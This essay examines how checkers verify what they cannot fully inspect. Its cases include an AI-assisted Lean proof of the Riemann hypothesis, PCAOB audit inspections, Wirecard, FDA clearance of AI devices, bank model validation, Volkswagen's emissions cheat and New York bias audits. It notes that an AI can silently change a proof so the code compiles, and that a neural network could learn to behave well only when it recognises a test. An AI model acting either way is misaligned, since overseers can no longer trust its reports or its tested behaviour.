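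The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets. Since 0 = 1 is not true in any such model, con-leche can't accept it. The proof covers mistakes in the program's design and in Lean's logic, but it assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler, which turns the program into machine instructions. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. De Moura (2026) argues in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

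These checks are partly circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a flawed proof through. Claude also helped produce the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche, and ran many of the checks for Sutherland and Rubinstein. Correlated errors would be a serious worry if only Claude's programs had accepted the Riemann proof, but people had written nanoda and lean4lean separately, and Sutherland and Rubinstein published what others need to repeat their checks.

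Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, thinks independent checkers are overrated. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared relying on one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either when the first breaks down. He would rather make the kernel simpler. Lean's kernel handles nested types directly, whereas the proof assistant Isabelle builds such features outside its kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in building them can't produce a contradiction. Only the kernel can create theorems in systems like Isabelle, so these systems don't need to store complete proofs for another program to check.

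Two days later de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search for bugs, so they don't contradict Paulson's claim about past false proofs, but they show that a second checker would have stopped someone who tried to exploit them. Paulson's comparison also leaves out a benefit of the stored Riemann proof, which is that people who did not trust one another's software could each check it with their own. But his case for a simpler kernel is strong, and Lean's developers are working on simpler ones too.

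Size may become the harder problem. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, which current methods for running outside checkers can't handle.

### When the computer proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but Buzzard found that for around 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, though someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

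A statement can also be subtly wrong. Buzzard's example is this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to be meaningful.

This slip would do no harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake is dangerous when it makes a theorem too easy to prove. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The condition "if n − 5 is less than 0" therefore never holds for any natural number n. A theorem that begins with it is true whatever follows, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

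The classification of finite simple groups shows how much a person may have to read to rule out such mistakes. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The statement is only a few lines long in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, but to understand it a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups carefully. He wrote that Axiom's proof was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

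That is better evidence than it may sound, but only that the definitions are not too narrow. If they had left out one of the 26 groups, the classification would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. If a definition let in groups that do not belong, the theorem would be weaker and might be easier to prove. A checker could test for this by proving known facts from the definitions, such as the exact number of elements in each exceptional group, but she would still need to know which facts to test.

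The Riemann proof largely avoided this problem because other people had fixed the statement in advance. Fukui suggests a public registry of open problems that would do the same for other famous conjectures, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection is an early version. Writing a formal statement can take a lot of work. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

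A formal theorem may also carry an assumption that the paper does not mention. Fukui, a psychiatrist, found one in his own work. He had written a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted it without looking for an error and advised him to formalise it. Lean checked most of the steps, but at the last one Fukui had to state a condition that his paper had omitted. He had wrongly assumed that an expression that is not an algebraic square can never equal a square number. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1 when t is 0. Lean verified only that the theorem follows if the missing condition holds, so a reader who overlooked the condition would have thought the problem solved.

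A correct formal theorem may not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. An AI that has to produce code that compiles can change an argument until it works, without saying so. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true, but the written proof that people will study may be wrong.

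Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the unsolvable halting problem. Their result rules out a program that translates every mathematical text faithfully, but a specialist may still be able to read one formal statement and decide whether it is the right one.

### Believing a proof before understanding it

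Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, rather than through a formal derivation. A computer-checked verification of a program is too long and tedious for anyone to do this, so they concluded that it would persuade nobody and that verification could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics.

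This prediction about belief did badly in 2026. A day or so after the release, Sutherland said the chance of anything being "fishy" in the Riemann proof was about zero, although nobody could explain it from end to end. On the same day as Alpöge, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's proof was in doubt by the evening, even though people could read it. By then the Riemann proof, which was unreadable, had passed nearly every check.

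De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that belief in a proof is partly social. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis because they had argued about the formal statement for years, written competing kernels, attacked them and published the bugs, and because dozens of people had then repeated the checks. They read and doubted as the three had described, but they examined the statement and the checkers rather than the full proof.

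This worked because the statement was one line long and used definitions that many people knew. The specifications of verified programs are rarely that short and familiar, and neither is the statement of the classification of finite simple groups in Tau Ceti. If nobody has read the 5,600 lines that define what a theorem means, a flawless check gives people little reason to believe the theorem they have in mind. The 1979 objection still applies to long specifications, even though it has failed for long proofs.

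Understanding also remains a concern. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and lose value as a proxy when machines can produce them without it. Understanding also matters in practice, because the proof covers only the simplest families of L-functions, and number theorists who want to extend it need to know why it works.

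Within two days, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, that derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other hypotheses stated in classical terms. Rubinstein does not prove any of the 13, and identifies which parts of the guide come from the Lean code. Another guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the code. Fukui calls the remaining work an "understanding debt".

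He also points out that this case can't show whether dozens of people would have lent their machines overnight to an unknown author. The kernel's result doesn't depend on the author's name, but someone has to run the kernel and read the statement first. In November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done this systematically for many of OpenAI's October papers. He had no reason to think the papers would fail.

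## Inspection records: what regulators find when they re-examine audits

Investors can't recheck an audit the way anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a public Lean proof, because the auditor's working papers are confidential. In the US, the PCAOB reads a selection of these papers on investors' behalf. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and it both writes the standards for audit firms and inspects the firms.

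### What the inspectors look at

The PCAOB inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and a few areas within each, such as revenue or inventory. They read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. If they still see a problem after discussing it with the firm, they describe it in writing and the firm can reply. The firm later receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to contest it.

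The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the published report, which covers audits where, in the PCAOB's view, the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one such audit, of a maker or seller of everyday consumer goods. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that some of the company's business units used to record revenue, and one of its revenue samples was too small.

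An auditor who skips a test may still approve correct figures, so a deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB often can't tell whether they were, because its inspectors see only the auditor's papers and the company's public statements, and have no direct access to the company's books or managers. The inspectors therefore measure how often auditors accept accounts without good grounds, not how often they make a false acceptance.

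Inspections occasionally uncover an error. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) reports that one of the firm's clients restated its accounts in connection with the 2024 inspection, and that EY had to reissue its report. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's own interpretation of the results, counts one restatement from the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025. That count is reassuring about the errors inspectors can find, but it is weak evidence about whether companies invented sales and documented them well, since the auditor's papers would probably look fine.

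### Which audits they pick

The firms have no say in which audits the PCAOB inspects. At Deloitte and at EY, the PCAOB picked 48 of the 64 audits it inspected in 2025 because they looked risky, and 12 at random. A specialist team picked the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work that firms send to offshore centres. The PCAOB warns that these audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between firms or years.

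The published rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for all of a firm's audits. They are too high if inspectors are good at picking weak audits. But inspectors read only part of each audit, so they miss deficiencies in the rest.

A larger random sample would give a better estimate. In 2025, none of the 24 audits picked at random at Deloitte and EY had a Part I.A deficiency. Under discovery sampling, the true rate could still be nearly 12%, even for just the kinds of work the inspectors examined.

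The table shows how many audits at the six largest firms had Part I.A deficiencies. The figures come from the inspection reports and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
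| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Big Four combined | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO USA | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

The four firms at the top of the table, the Big Four, audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

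Regulators elsewhere did not see the same improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys its members about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that in the 2025 survey, 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding. The share fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, but has risen every year since. National regulators define findings differently, so the 35% can't be compared directly with the PCAOB's 8%, but those differences don't as easily explain why the two rates have moved in opposite directions.

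### The dispute over the fall to 8%

The PCAOB published the Big Four's 2025 inspection results in August 2026, and some people found them hard to believe. George Kramer, a lawyer who had worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, made the sceptical case in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He asked whether the firms had transformed their work or the government had weakened their inspector.

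Kramer first ruled out luck, using calculations that Claude did and he checked. If nothing had really changed, a fall as large as the Big Four's would have a chance of about 1 in 14,000, and one as large as EY's about 1 in 6,000. A standard test on the figures in the table gives odds of the same order of magnitude. Singling out EY is slightly unfair because it had the largest fall of the four, but the odds are still about 1 in 1,500 after correcting for that.

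This argument treats the inspected audits as random draws, but three-quarters of them were not. It rules out chance, but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked or how hard they looked. In the reports on Deloitte and EY, the sudden drop came almost entirely in audits that inspectors had selected as risky. Among those, the number with deficiencies fell from 26 of 96 in 2024 to 6 of 96 in 2025. Among the two firms' other inspected audits, it had already fallen from 6 of 30 in 2023 to 1 of 31 in 2024, and in 2025 it was 0 of 32. The firms may have got better at difficult audits, but the inspectors may also have chosen easier ones or asked fewer questions.

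Kramer also thought the pace suspicious. Extending a straight line through the 2023 and 2024 rates gives 14% for 2025, not 8%. But two points are too few to establish a trend, and the rates had been low before. The Big Four's combined rate was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and Deloitte's was only 4%.

The PCAOB had come under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, later replaced most of the board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019 (PCAOB, 2026). Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the PCAOB's budget and about 5% to its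 staff. Disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that total fines halved.

Kramer suspected that the board had removed findings its staff had proposed. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but this time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, as if some firms had contested their drafts. The SEC can also overrule a finding after the board approves it, and the PCAOB (2026) updated one earlier inspection report because of an SEC decision. Kramer thought an SEC reversal was less likely for the Big Four, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC considers an appeal, and none had appeared. He acknowledged that he was speculating about a confidential process.

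The timing counts against much of his theory. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* objects that the new members arrived after the 2025 inspections. They arrived before the board approved the reports, however, so they could still have affected the results. But the acting chair announced lower preliminary rates on 25 September 2025, and a week later EY forecast a rate below 10%, as Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported. A rate below 10% allows at most six of EY's 64 audits, and the final number was three. If EY based its forecast on what inspectors had told it, the new board can explain little of the fall from 18.

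Inspectors may also have become more cautious. They did their 2025 work while Congress was considering whether to abolish their employer, the PCAOB, and may have pressed doubtful points less hard without being told to. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%, with steep falls at small US firms that have little political influence. That fits general leniency or general improvement better than favours for the Big Four. At foreign members of the global networks, however, the rate rose from 24% to 26%, which would be unexpected if inspectors had become more lenient everywhere. This comparison is rough because the PCAOB inspects different foreign firms each year.

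The firms credit their own efforts. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff had earlier linked the 2024 improvement to more work in person, better training and closer supervision. The benefits could well have continued into 2025. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes.

The firms already have some of the evidence that could settle the matter. They know which findings disappeared between the draft and final reports, and they are free to tell the audit committees of the companies that hire them. Kramer wants those committees to ask, and Congress to find out whether former EY staff at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of decisions about EY.

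Comparing drafts would not reveal whether inspectors had examined the audits less thoroughly. To test that, the PCAOB could give experienced inspectors a mixture of audit files from 2023 and 2025, with the dates and earlier findings removed, and see whether the newer files are better. It could also pick more audits at random. It now picks about 48 a year across the four firms, and would need about 130 to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 8%.

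### Wirecard and the money in Manila

An inspector who can tell when an auditor has too little evidence may still not notice that the evidence is fake. EY's German firm approved the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, for about ten years. In 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from Asian business that partner companies supposedly handled for it. Wirecard said a trustee held the proceeds for it in bank accounts. By the end of 2019 those accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet.

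The trustee was at first a small firm in Singapore, and the money was supposed to be at OCBC, one of the country's largest banks. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for the years 2016 to 2018 EY had not asked OCBC directly whether the money was there. It had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Wirecard had chosen the trustee, and the trustee was not the bank, so its confirmation was less independent than it looked. Singapore's prosecutors later charged a director of the trustee firm with falsifying letters about the balances.

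In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented much of the Asian business. Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate, presumably to clear its name. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the revenue was real and lacked adequate evidence for the trust accounts. By then Wirecard was saying the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines under a new trustee.

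EY now had confirmations that appeared to come from those banks, BDO Unibank (unrelated to the audit firm BDO) and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. In mid-June the banks told EY that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer. BDO Unibank said one of its employees had apparently made up a certificate. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020.

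The decisive check was a standard one, a reply from the bank itself, but it came years late. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries, and the certificate from inside a real bank supports that description for 2020. That description is a weaker defence for the years when nobody asked OCBC. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years.

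Confirming a bank balance works only if the auditor controls how her request reaches the bank and who can answer it. She should find the bank's address herself rather than take it from the company, and for a very large balance she may need a reply from head office. She can also ask for evidence that can't be forged on paper, such as a transfer of €100 million to an account she can see. Under the PCAOB's new confirmation standard, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors should confirm cash held by others or get equally direct evidence from outside the company.

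The people who exposed Wirecard were mostly journalists, whistleblowers and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls). Short sellers are also biased, but in the opposite direction from an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

### Who pays the checker

A company chooses, pays and can replace its auditor. The law gives much of this power to a board committee instead of the managers, but the company still pays the auditor.

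In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large firm judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting. No money was at stake, so the auditors had no reason to deliberately distort their answers. If the bias is mostly unconscious, threats of punishment may not remove it.

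The best field evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three colleagues, working with the state regulator, randomly assigned 473 factories to that system or to a new one, in which the regulator chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Under the new system, engineers also repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. The researchers reported in 2013 that auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and that the factories polluted less.

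This was a large effect in a randomised trial, but several things changed at once, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the source of the pay. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much. An engineer can also measure a chimney again the next day and get close to the true value, which isn't possible for a disputed estimate of a pension liability.

Evidence from company audits is less clear. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors more for other services, such as consulting. Also in 2002, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between such fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling company might fail. Neither study shows how auditors would behave if someone else paid them, because every company in both studies paid its own auditor.

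Defenders of the system point out that a large firm has hundreds of clients and a reputation to lose, which gives its leaders a good reason to care about quality. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, collapsed in 2002. The reason is weaker for a partner whose career may depend on one big client and who will probably have retired before anyone finds the mistake.

US rules allow the basic arrangement but ban particular conflicts of interest. Part I.C of each PCAOB inspection report lists apparent breaches. In 2025, those at Deloitte included unpaid fees, which can make an auditor a creditor of the company she is auditing. Those at EY included jobs and financial ties between the firm and its clients. The PCAOB notes that a breach doesn't necessarily mean the auditor lost her objectivity.

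The PCAOB's income comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector. But the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board. People argued over the 8% because outsiders could not tell whether this dependence on the SEC had affected the findings.

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus less on individual audits and more on each firm's quality-control system, which affects all of its audits. In a June 2026 speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he said that the PCAOB picks "a non-statistical sample of audits" and draws conclusions from it about a firm's whole system. He has also suggested using the firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks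 Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality-control systems.

Logothetis is right about the limits of the sample. But inspectors can find out whether a quality-control system works only by re-examining some of the audits it was supposed to protect, and a firm's own list of risky clients won't include the one it has misjudged or would prefer to hide. If the PCAOB adopts his plan, the small sample of 12 audits it picks at random from each large firm will become more important.

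## Regulatory records: how agencies approve algorithms they cannot see through

The PCAOB's inspectors depend on what an auditor wrote down, and agencies that oversee algorithms likewise depend heavily on files the producer compiled. Access to the code would often add little. Software that reads mammograms, for example, contains millions of numbers set by training, and a reviewer can't call any one of them right or wrong. Regulators therefore ask for other evidence, such as test results, an internal reviewer's report or a table of hiring rates.

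### Clearing a device by comparison with an older one

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the US usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices fall into the FDA's middle risk class. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most of them reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test performance, but the company doesn't have to show that patients do better.

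A company that makes software for marking suspected cancers typically tests it on stored images with known diagnoses. It may also ask radiologists to read the images with and without the software. The FDA reviews the design and results of these tests but does not normally run the software on its own images. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency calls this "a focused review" of safety and effectiveness, and says it considers whether the study covered a suitable range of patients.

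Suppose the software finds 180 of the 200 cancers in the test, or 90%. With only 200 cancers, the true rate on similar images could be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. That range doesn't account for differences in scanners or patients between hospitals. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. The summaries for 126 devices reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier, and those for 93 of the 130 did not report testing at more than one site.

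Comparing a device with its predicate lets a regulator judge it without understanding how it works. If the older device has done well in hospitals for years, a similar one probably will too. But the newer device can become a predicate itself. If each device could pass with a detection rate 2 percentage points below its predicate's, the fifth successor to one that found 90% of cancers might find only 80%. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues traced such chains in 2023 for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had a predicate without AI, and in radiology the software's task often changed along the chain. A predicate's good record is weak evidence that a device that does a different job by a different method will do well.

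According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* notes that no device on the list uses generative AI. The FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to test generative devices, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use, and on how to monitor them afterwards.

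### Approving changes in advance

The FDA clears devices on the assumption that they will stay much the same afterward, but companies want to retrain AI software as they collect more data. A significant change normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress gave companies another option, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then make those changes without another submission.

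A plan for the mammography software might allow the company to retrain it for a new make of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of images. This commits the company to a standard before it knows the result. However, the company could retrain the software many times and release whichever version passed. If the set contains 200 cancers, a version that finds only 85% of cancers in general has about a 3% chance of passing. If the company tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be roughly 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new images for each one.

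### Recalls and what they miss

A review of 691 AI devices, described in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), found that fewer than 2% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Companies had recalled 5.8% of the devices. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues found a similar share, with 60 of 950 devices recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. In many recalls, the company corrects the device, for example with a software update, rather than removing it.

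A company recalls a device only after someone notices a problem, so the lack of a recall does not show that the other 94% work well. Hospital staff will notice a program that crashes, but they are much less likely to notice one that misses 15% of cancers instead of the advertised 10%. In a clinic that sees 60 cancers a year, that is nine missed cancers instead of six. The difference could easily be chance, and some of the nine will go undetected for years.

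Someone would have to combine results from many hospitals to detect the difference. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use. Some people think the agency's current powers are enough. Randomised trials now support some mammography software, but the FDA did not need them to clear it.

### Effective challenge at banks

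Banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. A large bank may have thousands of models, so US supervisors mostly examine how the bank checks them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance built around "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has poor incentives if their bonus rises with the trading desk's profits, and no influence if the desk can ignore them.

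Under the 2011 guidance, validators assess whether a model's theory and assumptions make sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened, including by back-testing. For example, a common kind of model estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If the model is correct, losses should exceed its estimate on two or three days out of 250. International banking rules begin to penalise the bank when there are five such days.

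Even with a new outcome every day, back-testing is slow to separate good models from bad ones. A correct model has about an 11% chance of having five or more days in a year when losses exceed its figure. A model that underestimates the risk, so that losses exceed its figure on two days in a hundred, has about a 44% chance of having fewer than five. Back-testing is almost useless for a model of crises that happen once in 25 years.

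Validators can also compare the model with a benchmark, usually a second, often simpler model of the same thing. If the bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and the benchmark predicts 4%, someone has to explain the gap. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models were fitted to data from the same years. Before 2008, two mortgage models fitted to a long period of rising house prices could agree closely and both be badly wrong.

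In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, with the approval of its independent validators. The portfolio had helped push the bank over one of its risk limits, and the new model roughly halved the measured risk. The bank then lost about $6 billion on the portfolio. Its own investigation, published in January 2013, found that staff had been running the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The investigators thought the validators might have overlooked flaws because the office that wanted the model was pressing them to hurry.

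Supervisors can question validators and read their reports, and in stress tests the Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the largest banks. But supervisors keep their examination findings confidential, so outsiders hear mainly about the failures that cost billions and can't calculate how often validation fails.

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third agency replaced the guidance on model risk management in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports complaints that the old version was applied as a set of rigid rules, especially at small banks. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the new version keeps the same parts of validation but is more flexible about the validators' independence. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to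 follow the new guidance.

The agencies left generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, out of the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask the public for information about how banks use them. In the meantime, they expect banks to use their general risk management to guide controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*. American Banker published the objection that bankers now have to work out for themselves how to manage agentic AI.

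Novelty is a good reason not to write detailed rules that could be out of date in a year, but a weaker reason to leave these systems out of broad principles that nobody will enforce. Including them also poses a practical difficulty that the agencies did not mention in their bulletin. A model that predicts defaults can be checked against later events, but an AI agent that answers customers' complaints may produce nothing that a validator could back-test.

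### Volkswagen and the test on rollers

Device reviewers and bank validators mostly assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption was false for about 480,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the US, from model years 2009 to 2015.

To get a car approved, a manufacturer ran it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, and sent the emissions results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated the test on some cars in its own laboratory. Volkswagen's engine software detected tests by monitoring steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speeds follow the published schedule. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal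 limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

The EPA could have put every one of these cars on rollers and passed them all, because Volkswagen's software could detect the test while it was happening. Picking cars at random would not have helped either. Random selection works against an employee who hides his thefts in small payments because he can't tell which payments the auditor will examine, but the software could detect the test in whichever car the EPA picked.

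The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the deception while trying to show European regulators that diesels built for America's stricter limits ran cleanly on the road. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment and the roads probably did not cause the high readings. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

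The road tests showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and updated the software in a recall. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

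Regulators had already seen this trick in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled US charges that their engines used weaker emission controls on the highway than in the official test. The EPA later tested trucks with portable equipment, but it still tested cars mainly on rollers. The European Union added a road test to its approval procedure for cars in 2017.

Reading the software could also have revealed the deception. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues reported finding possible cheating code in more than 400 of the roughly 900 versions of engine software they searched. By then they knew what to look for, and engineers had written the code as explicit conditions. A trained neural network might contain no such conditions. It could also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour only in situations it could recognise as tests.

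### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city does not approve the tools itself. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

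When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The 2023 paper *Local Law 144* objects that this ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11.

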